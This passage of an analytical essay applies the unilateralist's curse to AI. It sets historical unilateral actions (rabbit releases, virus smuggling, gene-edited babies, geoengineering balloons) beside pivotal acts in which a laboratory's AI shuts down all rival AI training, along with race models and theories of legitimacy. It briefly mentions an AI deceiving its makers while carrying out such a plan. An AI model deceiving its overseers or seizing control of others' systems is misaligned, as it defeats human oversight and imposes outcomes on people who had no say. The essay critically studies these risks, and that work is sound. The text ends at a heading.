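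Lone initiative is much easier to defend when other people can refuse what it produces. In both examples, one optimist doesn't decide for everybody, because later testers can reject the drug and customers can ignore the product. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes a similar benefit of lone action, which it calls the flipside of the curse. If a single state learns how to make advanced AI safe and shares its method, others are likely to adopt it.

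Armstrong thinks the curse matters most where such checks are missing, as with tail risks (small chances of extreme harm), under-regulated areas and new technologies. His example of a tail risk is research that makes flu viruses more dangerous, which scientists defended with internal reviews designed for ordinary research. His example of weak regulation is leaded petrol, because governments in the 1920s could do little about pollution. New technology worries him most when a large company can give it to huge numbers of people at once. He puts future AI, though not the AI of 2016, in all three categories.

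### Better judgement and the right to decide

Bostrom and colleagues claim only a *prima facie* case for their principle, which is decisive where the curse outweighs any opposing bias. The principle can also favour action. Under the imagined-vote norm, an agent may go ahead if it correctly predicts that most of those able to act would approve.

But as the earlier example of five voting laboratories showed, agreement among those able to act does not by itself give them authority over everyone else affected. In the 2013 paper, Bostrom and colleagues note a parallel with the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's account of authority. Raz held that one person normally has authority over another if obeying would help the second person follow the reasons that apply to him better than relying on his own judgement would. On this view, the vote could bind the five laboratories, because each would make fewer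 mistakes by accepting the result. To argue that the vote also binds other people, its defenders would have to show that those people would do better to obey it than to follow their own judgement.

Violating the principle of conformity also differs from acting without legitimacy in what goes wrong. On one reading that Bostrom and colleagues allow, the norms of conformity are only guides to acting for the common good, so an agent who ignores them and happens to be right has been reckless but has done no further wrong. If she also lacked standing, the people whose lives she changed could complain that the decision wasn't hers to make, even though it turned out well for them.

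## People who took world-affecting technological action without permission

Bostrom and colleagues chose a Victorian landowner as their clearest historical example of one person's action going wrong. His case and those below differ in scale and motive, but in each of them somebody used a technology or released an organism in a way that affected many people who had no say. Together, the cases are a rough test of whether the unilateralist's curse explains what such people do.

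### Thomas Austin's rabbits

Thomas Austin, an English settler in the Australian colony of Victoria, wanted to hunt rabbits on his estate, and his family in Somerset sent him some. Twenty-four reached Melbourne on Christmas Day 1859. According to Bostrom and colleagues, he reportedly thought a few rabbits "could do little harm". Six years later he told a local newspaper that he had killed 20,000 rabbits on his land, which he took as proof of how well English rabbits bred.

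The rabbits' descendants spread by about 100 km a year. Within fifty years they occupied an area thirteen times the size of the species' native range in Iberia, the fastest colonization on record for an introduced mammal. *A single introduction of wild rabbits triggered the biological invasion of Australia* (Alves, Carneiro and colleagues, 2022) puts the cost to farming at about $200 million a year. Rabbits also affect 322 of Australia's listed threatened species, according to *The impact of integrating rabbit haemorrhagic disease virus (K5) release*. Australians tried large-scale rabbit-proof fences, which failed, and later used viruses.

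Austin didn't need permission to bring in rabbits. *The Changing Legal Status of Cats in Australia* describes settlers of the time bringing in new species "with impunity". The farmers and Aboriginal people whose land the rabbits would strip had no part in the decision.

Alves and colleagues cite records of more than 90 importations of rabbits to Australia before Austin's, at least 30% of them reported as releases into the wild. Bostrom and colleagues make it sound as if others had considered the idea and held back when they write that Australia had virtually no wild rabbits in the mid-nineteenth century, although many people could have introduced them. Most of the earlier rabbits were domestic, some with floppy ears and fancy coats, and they died out or stayed near where they started. Austin's shipment included wild rabbits. When Alves and colleagues compared the genes of 62 rabbits from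 across the Australian mainland, 57 belonged to a single group, whose ancestry pointed to his release.

Dozens of people had done much the same thing before Austin, and seventy years of nearly harmless releases gave him some reason for confidence. He was not unusually optimistic, so more caution about being an outlier would not have helped him. His release differed from the earlier ones in a way that nobody then knew was important, and the model of the unilateralist's curse leaves out such differences.

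### Two viruses released against rabbits

Myxoma, one of the viruses Australia turned to, comes from American rabbits and can kill nearly every European rabbit it infects. Researchers tested its lethality and its effect on other species in the 1930s, and from December 1950 it spread from official trial sites across the south-east of the country, as *Myxoma Virus and the Leporipoxviruses* recounts. In June 1952 a retired French physician, Paul-Félix Armand-Delille, released the virus at Maillebois, west of Paris, to rid his estate of rabbits. He expected the estate's walls to contain it, but it spread across France and much of western Europe.

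The release cut rabbit numbers by more than 90%, according to *Exploring Host–Pathogen Interactions through Biological Control*, and harmed predators that depend on rabbits, such as the Iberian lynx. Any landowner who could obtain a sample might have done the same. Armand-Delille had not asked the farmers who gained from the release, the hunters and rabbit breeders who lost, or the neighbouring countries. A French court fined him a small sum, and in 1956 a senior forestry official gave him a gold medal.

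The Australian programme gave him less support than it may have seemed to, because the rabbit was an invader in Australia but is native to southern France and Iberia, where other species depend on it. The harm was also slow to appear. In 2018 a form of the virus that had adapted to hares emerged in Spain and sharply reduced the Iberian hare population, and *Outbreak of an Emerging Recombinant of Myxoma Virus ha‐MYXV* now reports it in Austrian hares. The people who awarded his medal in 1956 could not have taken this into account.

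New Zealand's government refused to let farmers import myxoma, a rabbit virus, in the 1980s. On 2 July 1997 the deputy head of its agriculture ministry refused a second rabbit virus, calicivirus, which had already escaped from a research programme in Australia. Somebody had smuggled it in by then or did so soon afterwards. Farmers spread it widely before officials discovered it and accepted its use. The smugglers were still unknown when the Parliamentary Commissioner for the Environment, New Zealand's environmental watchdog, reviewed the affair in *The Rabbit Calicivirus Disease (RCD) Saga* (1998).

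Rabbit numbers fell greatly in many regions but recovered in some as survivors acquired antibodies, according to Landcare Research's *Evolution of rabbit haemorrhagic disease virus in New Zealand*. Pet and farm rabbits were still dying years later, an animal welfare charity complained in Scoop's *SPCA Warns Of Calicivirus Threat* (2005). The charity was objecting to regional councils' plans to release more of the virus, as the smugglers had done.

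The Commissioner thought the smuggling had been "highly probable". Since 1979 the government had moved the cost of rabbit control onto farmers, while ministers praised biological control and the government funded years of research on it. The official who refused the application accepted that the virus would not endanger people or other species, but refused because he doubted that the virus would work well and that the applicants could manage it. Earlier applications for biological controls had mostly been decided on safety, so farmers had reason to think they faced a special test. A public information campaign may also have helped some of them decide for themselves that the virus was worth importing.

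This judgement relies on hindsight, and the Commissioner did not argue that the threat of smuggling should have changed the decision. But it suggests that the unilateralist's curse explains only a small part of what happened. The smugglers were bolder than other farmers, but so many helped to spread the virus that the smugglers were hardly alone in their opinion. They disagreed with the regulator and stood to gain if they were right.

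### The hydrogen bomb article

The case of *The Progressive*, an American political magazine, fits the model more closely. In 1979 its staff pieced together how a hydrogen bomb works and prepared to publish the explanation. They believed that secrecy let a small security elite make nuclear policy without public scrutiny. They accepted that publication might help countries such as India, Pakistan and South Africa build the bomb, but thought weakening the secrecy was worth that risk.

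Bostrom and colleagues say that only four governments were thought to know how to build a hydrogen bomb, and that each had chosen to keep it secret. But five had tested hydrogen bombs by 1968, which slightly strengthens the point. The American government won a court order blocking the article, then dropped the case after a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter containing similar information. The magazine published the article later that year, and nobody went to prison.

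No state is known to have built a hydrogen bomb with the article's help, but one that had would be unlikely to announce it. Bostrom and colleagues think it is perhaps too soon to say whether publication was wrong. Their example has the same weakness as Ellsberg's. Governments that own a weapon have selfish reasons to stop others from learning how it works, so their silence was poor evidence that disclosure would harm humanity.

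### He Jiankui's gene-edited children

In November 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. A third child with edited genes was born the following year. He wanted to make the children resistant to HIV, which their fathers carried, although fertility clinics already had reliable ways to stop a father from passing on the virus. Unlike the changes made by ordinary gene therapy, these could pass to the children's descendants.

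In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had created the first gene-edited babies. Many laboratories could have attempted this. Three years earlier, the organizers of an international summit on gene editing had said it would be irresponsible to go ahead until the safety questions were settled and there was broad agreement in society. Several American scientists knew something of his plans, and some advised him to stop, but none of them told the public. The parents had agreed to take part, but the children could not consent. The ethics approval he presented was forged.

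A Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison in 2019 and found that he had acted for fame and profit. China had official guidelines against implanting edited embryos when he began, but made it a specific crime only afterwards. It is still unclear whether the editing harmed the children born from the embryos.

Of all these actors, he best fits the description of an optimistic outlier. Well-informed peers had considered the step and most had judged it premature, but he rated it more highly and went ahead. He probably differed from them in more than his estimate of the common good, since being first would make him famous. His colleagues' warnings also reached him before he acted, whereas the threshold rule described earlier is for agents who can't learn what the others think.

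### Make Sunsets

Luke Iseman and Andrew Song founded the American company Make Sunsets in 2022. It releases balloons of sulphur dioxide into the upper atmosphere, where the gas forms particles that reflect sunlight, and it sells "cooling credits" to pay for them. After early launches in Mexico, the Mexican government announced in January 2023 that it would prohibit such experiments. The company continued its launches in the United States.

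Most others with similar ideas have not got as far. Marcus reports in *Companies are coming up with plans to block out the sun* that SCoPEx, a planned test in Sweden, ended in 2021 after objections from the Saami people and others. A sea-salt spraying trial in California closed in 2024 after residents complained that nobody had consulted them. Stardust Solutions, a better-funded company, has raised $60 million for reflective particles and says it wants governments to have the option ready.

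The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) knew about Make Sunsets in 2023 but took no action until April 2025, when it demanded information about more than 124 launches. Iseman told Inside Climate News, in *As EPA Rolls Back Regulations for Large Industrial Polluters*, that the demand was frightening for a two-person startup whose main office is a motorhome. The company reports releasing about 0.1 tons of the gas by May 2025. The EPA's *Government Action* page calls this amount extraordinarily low and says the agency is reviewing whether it has the power to stop the launches. Congress has passed no law specifically on cooling the planet, though operators must notify another agency at least ten days before they modify the weather.

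The Lion's *‘Terrible idea’* reports that in 2026 the EPA's head, Lee Zeldin, called geoengineering a "terrible idea" but said only that a larger release would be a clearer potential violation of the Clean Air Act. On 2 December, Green Prophet's *What happened to Make Sunsets?* (2026) found no public record of a federal order to shut the company down. Make Sunsets reported $527,318 in cash, which it expected to last thirteen months, and November revenue of $10,328. Nobody has independently checked those figures or shown that the company's balloons have caused measurable cooling.

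Make Sunsets is therefore better evidence about permission than about harm. Its founders went ahead where other projects gave way to objections, which fits the curse, but they also earn money from each launch. Its launches also don't show that a small company could cool the whole planet. The Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) reports a researcher's conclusion that rogue players are unlikely to take control of the Earth's temperature. If so, far fewer actors could cool the planet than could launch a balloon. Governments raise a separate concern. In *Planetary Power*, Lazard (2026) warns that states and companies increasingly pursue these technologies for strategic advantage while governance lags behind.

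### Petrov's false alarm

People often cite Stanislav Petrov as the opposite of a reckless unilateralist. On 26 September 1983 he was the duty officer at a Soviet early-warning centre when its satellite system reported an American missile launch, and then four more. He told his superiors it was a false alarm. He reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, and ground radar showed nothing. The satellites had mistaken sunlight on clouds for launches.

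Petrov's judgement may have mattered enormously, but it fits the model badly. He had no power to launch anything and could only pass a warning up the chain of command, where his superiors might have rejected it. He also wasn't one of several people who had each considered the same initiative. He had to judge whether the reported missiles existed, and nobody thought that retaliating against a false alarm would serve the common good.

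If anything, Petrov was closer to the spoiler case, since he was one evaluator in a hierarchy, but his block was correct. He also had standing, because assessing the alarm was his job. People who cite him to argue against acting alone overlook that he, too, relied on his own judgement over his instruments.

### How well the cases fit the curse

| Case | Was the actor an optimistic outlier? | Main motive | Had peers considered the step and declined? |
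|---|---|---|---|
| Austin | No | Sport | No, many had released rabbits |
| Armand-Delille | Unclear | Protecting his estate | No clear evidence |
| New Zealand smugglers | Only partly | Livelihood | The regulator had refused, but many farmers approved |
| *The Progressive* | Yes, compared with governments | Public debate | Yes, partly from self-interest |
| He Jiankui | Yes | Helping patients, and fame | Yes |
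| Make Sunsets | Probably | Cooling the planet, and sales | Some had, and others met opposition |

None of the six cases is a clean example of well-meaning people who differ only in the errors in their estimates. In most of them, the actor kept much of the benefit, or cared about it more than other people did, while strangers bore much of the harm. Economists would call this an externality, and it would lead to harmful action even if every estimate were perfect.

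The distinction affects the remedy. Learning about the curse gives a well-meaning agent a reason to raise her threshold for acting, but a farmer who knows exactly what his neighbours think and wants the virus anyway needs a rule he regards as fair or a penalty he fears. The experiments by Lewis and colleagues remain better evidence for the curse itself than the farmer's case is.

### What a list of famous cases can support

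Austin's rabbits show how misleading such a list can be. More than 90 importations came before his, and hardly anyone remembers them. Someone who judged the danger of releasing rabbits from the famous case alone would greatly overestimate how often a release led to disaster. Releasing rabbits could still have been a bad bet, because one disaster was so large, but we would need to include the forgotten cases to work that out.

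A list of scandals has the opposite bias to a history of successful mavericks, but both leave out people who quietly held back. A scientist who thinks of a dangerous experiment and drops it usually leaves no paper, court case or newspaper story, and the public learned about Petrov only in the 1990s. Without a count of the people who could have acted and didn't, we can't use these cases to estimate how often somebody acts alone, or to test the model's main prediction, that the chance of this rises with the number of people able to act.

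These cases are also imperfect guides to an act that would irreversibly affect all of humanity. The rabbits spread across one continent. Myxoma virus is probably in Europe for good, but it doesn't infect people. Published knowledge of the hydrogen bomb can spread everywhere and can't be withdrawn, but only a state with large resources could use it. He Jiankui's edits are heritable, but he made them in only three children. The sulphur from a few balloons falls out of the air within a few years.

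Even a biased sample can show that something is possible, so these cases still support some modest lessons. Refusing permission doesn't remove the ability to act. New Zealand's regulator controlled legal imports of the virus but not what farmers carried in their luggage, and the court order against *The Progressive* did not restrain other people who had worked out the same secret. Private confidence in containment can also be badly wrong, as Armand-Delille's was. *Domestic European Rabbits Oryctolagus cuniculus*, a review of rabbit diseases, describes confining such viruses as nearly impossible, even between countries.

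Penalties were often weak. Austin faced none, Armand-Delille was fined but soon received a medal, and Make Sunsets has received a letter. He Jiankui was the exception, but his prison sentence came after the children were born. Several of the rules also came after the act. Mexico announced its ban after Make Sunsets launched its balloons, China created its criminal offence after the births, and today's strict controls on research into viruses for pest control did not exist when Armand-Delille opened his sample.

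These cases do not show that rules generally fail. People are most likely to act alone where rules are weak, and when a strong rule deters someone, there is no case to report. The cases better support the worry that enforcement can come too late. Zeldin's position is that the legal case against Make Sunsets grows clearer as its releases grow larger. That approach is workable for balloons because the first hundred do almost nothing, but it would be useless against an action that has its full effect the first time someone takes it.

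## Whether the curse tells against pivotal acts or against AGI builders

Launching a superintelligence could have its full effect the first time anyone did it, and so could a worldwide shutdown of AI training. The unilateralist's curse seems to count against both. We will call an actor like the laboratory in the shutdown case, which stops everyone else's work, the intervener. The builder is a company that launches an AI powerful enough to be lethal. The argument against the intervener goes like this:

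1. Several actors can impose a worldwide shutdown, or soon will be able to.
2. Each estimates the value of doing so with some error.
3. The one that acts will be the most confident in its own AI and the most alarmed by its rivals.
4. Its estimate is therefore probably too high.
5. So the shutdown is probably a mistake.

The argument against the builder is nearly the same:

1. Many laboratories can launch a potentially lethal AI, or soon will be able to.
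2. Each estimates the danger with some error.
3. The first to launch will be the one that rates the danger lowest.
4. Its estimate of the danger is therefore probably too low.
5. So the launch is probably a mistake.

Neither argument's conclusion follows, because people can overestimate the value of an action that is good anyway. Suppose six builders act on their raw estimates, and launching is equally likely to be good or bad, as in the earlier calculation of thresholds. If all we learn is that somebody launched, the chance that the launch was bad falls from 50% to about 42%, since builders are more likely to launch when launching is good. The curse makes somebody's decision to act weak evidence for the action, but it can't make that decision evidence against it.

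If one of the six launches and the other five had the same chance but declined because they judged that a launch would do harm, the probability that the launch is bad rises to 94%. With only two possible actors, one who launches and one who declines, it stays at 50%.

Whether the curse applies depends largely on why the others haven't acted. The first builder to launch may simply have finished first. If so, the argument's third premise is false, and the rivals' inaction isn't evidence of their opinions. (Speed and optimism probably go together to some extent, because a company that sees little danger spends less time on testing.) Similarly, if only one laboratory has a system strong enough to impose a shutdown, the others haven't declined to impose one, because they never had the option.

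### Six builders and two interveners

Fewer actors could stop all AI training than could launch a dangerous system, but the decision to intervene may be harder to judge, so interveners are not necessarily the smaller problem. An intervener has to estimate the danger of the rival's AI, the safety of its own, whether the shutdown would reach every project, and how governments would respond over years of enforcement. If those four estimates had independent errors, each with a standard deviation of 1, the total error would have a standard deviation of 2.

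The numbers of actors below are invented to illustrate how the two considerations trade off. The last two columns give the chance that at least one actor takes the step.

| Who could act | Standard deviation of errors | Step worth −1 | Step worth −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six builders | 1 | 64.5% | 0.8% |
| Two interveners | 1 | 29.2% | 0.3% |
| Two interveners | 2 | 52.2% | 12.9% |
| One intervener | 2 | 30.9% | 6.7% |

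Cutting the number of actors from six to two more than halves the chance that someone takes a moderately bad step, but doubling their error undoes most of that gain. For very bad steps, the two less accurate interveners are more dangerous than the six fairly accurate builders. At least one of the two interveners would take a step worth −3 about one time in eight, while the builders would almost never take one. The two groups are equally dangerous when the harm is about 1.3.

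This comparison depends on the builders judging more accurately, which is doubtful. Nobody has launched a superintelligence before, so their errors may be just as large. If their errors have a standard deviation of 2, at least one of the six builders would take a step worth −1 in 89% of cases and a step worth −3 in 34%.

The number of actors able to intervene is also uncertain. In the discussion of Critch's *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), one commenter concluded that a laboratory that destroyed its rivals' chips would then have to become something like a world government. If so, perhaps nobody can intervene yet. The curse won't apply to the first actor that can, since nobody else will be able to intervene, but the last row of the table shows that this actor could still easily be wrong.

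Having more AGI builders also raises the total risk, even if every builder knows the exact risk of its own launch. If each launch has an independent 5% chance of causing a disaster, six launches have a 26% chance of causing at least one. Better estimates wouldn't lower that figure, but it would fall if there were fewer launches or if a safe early system helped protect people from later ones.

### Shared errors, mixed motives and different actors

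Builders read the same papers and hire each other's staff. If this gives the errors of each pair a correlation of 0.5, the chance that at least one of six builders takes a step worth −1 falls from 64.5%, the figure for independent errors, to about 45%. The likely interveners may have even more in common, since they would mostly be persuaded by the same arguments about catastrophe. One worried laboratory should therefore take little reassurance from another's agreement.

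In the model, everyone wants what is best for all. We stipulated that the laboratory in the shutdown case wants this too, so the curse applies to it directly. AGI builders also want profits and prestige, and to that extent they are more like the farmers who smuggled the rabbit virus than like well-meaning people who make mistakes.

But builders often claim a public motive too. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, notes that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have each defended joining the race partly by arguing that someone else would handle AI worse. If they are sincere, builders differ less from interveners than it seems, because each thinks the world is safer with its own system in the lead.

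That belief conflicts with another assumption of the model, that an action has the same value whoever takes it. In his post, Critch rejects this assumption for shutdowns. He thinks humanity should have ways to disable the hardware behind a runaway AI in an emergency, but that AGI laboratories are the wrong groups to plan for it. He worries that such a plan would cause fear, and that an AI carrying it out might be deceiving its makers.

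If actors really differ in how safely they would act, part of the most confident one's lead is justified. Suppose half the variance in six laboratories' estimates reflects such differences and the rest is error. On average, the highest estimate will be about 1.27 standard deviations above the mean, and half of that lead will be real. The laboratory can't tell from its own estimate how much of its lead is error. It needs someone else to test its AI, preferably someone equally willing to report that the system is safe or unsafe.

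A shutdown vetoes everyone else's AI development, so an intervener is also a potential spoiler. If that development would be worth +1 and two interveners judge it with errors of standard deviation 2, the chance that at least one wrongly stops it is 52.2%, the same figure as before with the signs reversed. The principle of conformity therefore gives no general reason to favor either the actor who launches or the actor who prevents a launch.

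### The dispute over competition

Defenders of AI development have a more direct answer to the curse. Sharpe (2025), in *What if we just…didn't build AGI?*, blames the race on a coordination problem in which everyone might privately agree that racing without safety guarantees is madness, but nobody wants to urge caution while others surge ahead. Matthew Barnett disputed this in the comments on the Effective Altruism Forum. He wrote that a company's engineers and investors would die in an extinction like everyone else, and that the public would share in the higher incomes and medical breakthroughs if things went well. He concluded that a company weighing its own interests already considers many of the harms and benefits to society, and that companies make different choices because they disagree about the size of the risks and benefits.

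Barnett's explanation removes the coordination problem by bringing back the curse, because companies that estimate the same danger differently and can each act alone are almost exactly what the model describes. Another commenter similarly said that the least worried players set the level of risk for everybody.

Barnett replied that the curse is mainly a worry when an initiative is bad. He said it usually helps good projects, and that regulators who can veto them create the opposite curse. He is right about the model, in which six builders would all wrongly reject a launch worth +1 only about once in 60,000 cases. But the builders don't know whether a launch is good, which is why they need a policy. A policy of acting on the most favourable estimate does well if bad launches are rare or repairable, and Barnett would have to show that they are.

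His point about regulators also needs qualifying, because one country's regulator can block a project worldwide only if the builders can't move elsewhere or the country controls something they all need, such as advanced chips. Otherwise its veto applies only within its borders, and the most permissive country determines whether the project goes ahead.

The two commenters came closer to agreeing about competition. Barnett's opponent argued that a company counts only the risk it adds to what its rivals are already doing. Falling a few months behind might mean selling at a loss while competitors earn margins of 50%, so slightly more danger can seem worth accepting to survive. The rivals then also accept slightly more danger, starting from a higher level of risk. By this account, most company leaders who expect to build AGI would like a year or two for safety testing when they get close, but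 competition prevents it.

Barnett accepted that companies take more risk under competition, but he doubted that the effect was large enough to make the best pace of development meaningfully slower than the actual one. He argued that if companies wanted collective restraint, they would lobby for international measures that slowed everyone down, and in 2025 he knew of no such lobbying. This is a reasonable test, but it has to be repeated as companies change their positions. Lobbying would also be ambiguous evidence of a desire for restraint, since the leading company might welcome rules that held back its challengers.

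### How a race can go wrong without any mistakes

Tan gives the argument from competition a mathematical form. Two players are racing to deploy AGI. Deployment costs I and creates a prize worth V if the AI is safe, which has probability π. If the AI is unsafe, both players lose D. The first to deploy, the leader, gets a share 1 − S of the prize, and the follower gets S. Their expected payoffs are

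Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D.

The expected loss from a disaster, (1 − π)D, appears in both lines, so it cancels out when a player compares leading with following. If S is below one half, leading is better whenever V is greater than I / [(1 − 2S)π], however bad the disaster would be.

For example, let I = 1, π = 0.8 and S = 0, so that the winner takes everything. Each player would rather lead if the prize is worth more than 1.25. But if D = 100, deploying has a positive expected payoff only if the prize is worth more than 26.25. Tan calls the range between these two thresholds the "suicide region", where players race to deploy even though they expect a loss. Raising D to 1,000 leaves the first threshold at 1.25 and moves the second to 251.25, so a worse disaster makes the region larger.

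This is a different mechanism from the curse. Tan's players both know the true risk, whereas six well-meaning builders who knew that a launch was harmful would never launch. Sharing evidence or voting on the facts would reduce the curse, but it would not stop players who already agree about the facts from racing. For them, Tan proposes changing the payoffs, either by making the leader put up money that it loses if it deploys unsafely or by promising the follower part of the prize. In the example with D = 100, the follower's share would have to be about 49% for the leader to wait until deployment was worthwhile for the two players together.

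The cancellation relies on Tan's strong assumption that the race is already under way and that if one player waits, its rival will deploy at the same risk. The follower's payoff is therefore what it gets when the rival deploys. If neither deployed, both would get nothing, which is better than the loss they expect in the suicide region. Tan contrasts his model with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which mutual restraint is stable once the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of being first. The size of the disaster therefore matters again if a player believes that its own restraint would affect the rival's decision.

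Tan connects his model with the unilateralist's curse only when he lets the players disagree about safety. Suppose a player thinks its own AI has an 80% chance of being safe and the rival's only 70%. Leading then has an extra benefit, which he calls the saviour premium:

D(π_self − π_rival).

With D = 100 the premium is 10, which exceeds the cost of deployment, so the player would deploy even if the prize were worthless. If both players think this way, at least one is wrong, and greater fear of disaster makes them race harder.

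This is closer to ordinary overconfidence than to the curse, though Tan presents it as a formal version of the curse. Two players who each overrate themselves will race even if neither is unusual. It becomes the curse when their errors about who is safer vary and the one with the largest overestimate moves first. Overconfidence and the curse probably occur together. The premium also describes the intervener well. The laboratory in the shutdown case uses its own AI because it trusts that system more than its rival's.

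### States that hold out against an agreement

An international agreement would avoid having one actor decide, but a single refusal can block a good agreement. Suppose ten states must all join an agreement worth +1, and the errors in their estimates of its value have a standard deviation of 1. Each state wrongly refuses with probability 15.9%, so at least one holds out 82.2% of the time. An intervener might take this as proof that waiting for an agreement is hopeless.

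The figure depends heavily on requiring unanimity. If any eight of the ten are enough, the agreement fails only about 20% of the time, and an agreement worth −1 would still pass only about once in 75,000 cases. Whether eight are enough depends on which two stay out. A ban could probably survive without two countries that have few advanced chips, but not without the United States or China. The piecemeal approach in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* has an advantage here because early members can start work before the last ones are convinced.

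States also watch each other, so their decisions aren't independent. In the comments on Sharpe's essay, the researcher Carl Shulman warned that if the United States slowed down without a binding agreement, its lead would shrink, leaving less time for safety work when it mattered most. He supported coordinated restraint between governments but opposed an early pause by one country alone. A commenter called Larks replied that one country's pause might instead give the other a comfortable lead, persuade it to pause too, or slow its progress because it had been copying the leader. Shulman thought the first two outcomes were less likely and saw some truth in the third, but still expected the gap to close.

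If Shulman is right, a single important holdout can make it sensible for other states to leave, so one state's error can make the agreement fail even without a formal veto. In Larks's second scenario, one state's decision to join could bring in others. The simple calculation leaves out both effects, as well as governments that hold out for better terms.

### An actor that finds itself able to act

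Critch mostly objects to planning a pivotal act, which leaves open what a careful laboratory should do if it becomes able to carry one out without having planned to. In a comment on *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, the blogger Scott Alexander agreed that nobody should found a "Let's Commit A Pivotal Act AI Company", but suggested that someone who ended up with the ability perhaps should use it. He meant this as a norm for good people who care about the world. He argued that people who want power will act whatever the norm is, and that good people needn't race each other because they should be equally happy for any other good person to get there first.

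Laboratories will race each other if they disagree about whose AI is safe. A laboratory can admire its rival's staff and still think they are about to kill everyone by accident, and the saviour premium then gives it a reason to hurry. The norm also leaves each laboratory to decide whether it is one of the good ones.

Alexander pointed out that a laboratory with this ability should expect others to be close behind, and should conclude that existing regulation is too weak, because it failed to stop the laboratory. Both are reasons not to wait. But if others will soon be able to act too, the laboratory is entering a unilateralist situation and should raise its threshold for acting. The weakness of existing rules also does not show how governments would react once they saw what the system could do. Critch recommends showing surprising capabilities to neutral, influential outsiders well before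 that point, so that they can help bring in regulation.

Other commenters thought this naive. One noted that governments had not banned gain-of-function research, which makes pathogens more dangerous, even after scientists demonstrated frightening results. Another answered that a convincing demonstration that an AI could overthrow a government would threaten states more directly than a virus does. Neither argument settles how governments would respond, but an AI laboratory can't claim that they refused to act if it has shown them no such demonstration.

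Alexander worried that someone might rush into a pivotal act without being sure that their AI was safe. He thought ordinary cost-benefit analysis could handle this, and asked whether there was any reason to expect teams to be systematically biased in this calculation. The unilateralist's curse is a reason to distrust the calculation of the team that acts, even if no team is biased.

It is also hard to see how a laboratory could acquire this ability innocently, since, as Critch argues, a project capable of a pivotal act would alarm others long before it acted. A well-known norm that careful laboratories will stop everyone else once they can would give rivals much the same reason for fear as an explicit plan. Keeping the norm secret would avoid some of that fear but also prevent laboratories from comparing their estimates. One commenter, who took pivotal acts more seriously than Alexander did,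 wanted the major players to discuss them openly, much as strategists had to work out nuclear deterrence once the bomb existed. Open discussion would at least expose the most extreme estimates to criticism.

A narrower version of Alexander's norm seems defensible as a guide to judgement. A laboratory should not set out to acquire the power to stop everyone else. If it has that power anyway, it should find out who else could act and which of them have considered it and declined. The more that have declined, the stronger its own evidence needs to be. People with no stake in the laboratory's success should test its AI. The laboratory should consider acting alone only if doing so still looks clearly favourable after these checks and waiting for others to decide would mean losing the chance. It would need to arrange most of the checks in advance, because it could hardly start on them in an emergency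 that left only a few weeks to act.

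## Legitimacy from participation and legitimacy from results

Suppose the laboratory in the shutdown case has checked its judgement as carefully as anyone could. Outsiders have tested its AI, and the laboratory knows who else could act. It is right about the rival, and the shutdown works. Whether it had the right to impose the shutdown depends on where such a right comes from.

The German sociologist Max Weber based legitimacy on what people believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) lists his three sources of this belief: people may accept an order because it is old, because they have faith in its rulers, or because they trust its legality. Weber thought such belief made an order more stable than self-interest or habit did. In this sociological sense, the laboratory would become legitimate if enough people were grateful to it and came to think it had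 the right to decide.

Normative theorists ask whether people would be correct to think so, but they disagree about what legitimacy has to justify. John Rawls thought it was mainly coercion. Joseph Raz thought it was authority, which includes the power to give other people duties. A laboratory that disables computers remotely coerces people from the first day. It needs authority only if it expects engineers and governments to stop looking for a way around the shutdown because they have a duty to, and not just because they can't find one.

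The political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished two sources of democratic legitimacy. Input legitimacy comes from the participation of the people governed, and output legitimacy comes from good results for them. Vivien Schmidt, who like Scharpf wrote mainly about the European Union, added "throughput" legitimacy, which depends on whether the process is competent, open and accountable. She argued that a good process can't make up for missing participation or bad results, though a corrupt or incompetent one can discredit both. The laboratory gets excellent results without the participation of the people affected. Its outside testers improve the process a little, but in Schmidt's view that can't make up for the missing participation.

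### The case from results

Thomas Hobbes made an early version of the argument from results. He thought that people could create a sovereign by agreement or by submitting to a power that threatened them, and that either kind of sovereign was legitimate as long as it protected them. His argument would strongly support the laboratory's claim to legitimacy, but it would also support the claim of almost any conqueror who kept order.

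Raz's account is more demanding. As an earlier section noted, he held that one person normally has authority over another if obeying would help the second person follow the reasons that already apply to him. Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, sets out two further conditions. The matter must be one where getting it right is more important than deciding for oneself, and the authority must base its orders on an attempt to weigh the reasons that apply to its subjects. Applied to the laboratory, the argument is:

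1. Everyone already has very strong reasons not to launch, or help to launch, an AI that would kill everybody.
2. If people rely on their own judgement, somebody will act against those reasons.
3. People would follow those reasons better by accepting the laboratory's stop.
4. Whether to run this risk is not something that people should each decide for themselves.
5. The laboratory has honestly tried to weigh everyone's reasons, not just its own.
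6. So it has authority over AI training.

One objection to the third premise is that some people lose by the shutdown, such as a dying patient whose only hope was a treatment that AI might have found. But the reasons that count in Raz's account include moral ones, and the patient has a strong moral reason not to risk everyone else's life. The philosopher Christopher Wellman similarly thinks that states may restrict a person's liberty partly because of the benefits to others.

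The fourth premise is plausible for a single launch. Raz wanted to protect people's freedom to shape their own lives, such as by choosing their projects and relationships, and nobody needs a lethal AI to do that. The premise becomes less plausible the longer the shutdown lasts. After thirty years, the laboratory would have decided a good deal about what medicine people had and what work they did. MIRI's plan to postpone the large decisions about the future fits Raz's condition well, provided that the delay eventually ends.

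The fifth premise excludes some actors who produce good results. A company that stopped its rivals to protect its market share would fail it even if doing so saved everyone.

Even if all the premises hold, they support authority only over AI developers, because most people don't train AI and have nothing to obey. The shutdown does not help a farmer in Kenya follow her reasons any better. She has lost any influence over a decision about her future, and this argument does not address that loss. The most common moderate criticism of Raz, which he responds to in *The Problem of Authority*, is that political authority requires a special bond between rulers and the people they rule. According to Kirby, Raz allowed that consent or identification with a community could make the difference in marginal cases, but not that either could replace the benefit to the person who obeys.

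### If the shutdown succeeds by luck

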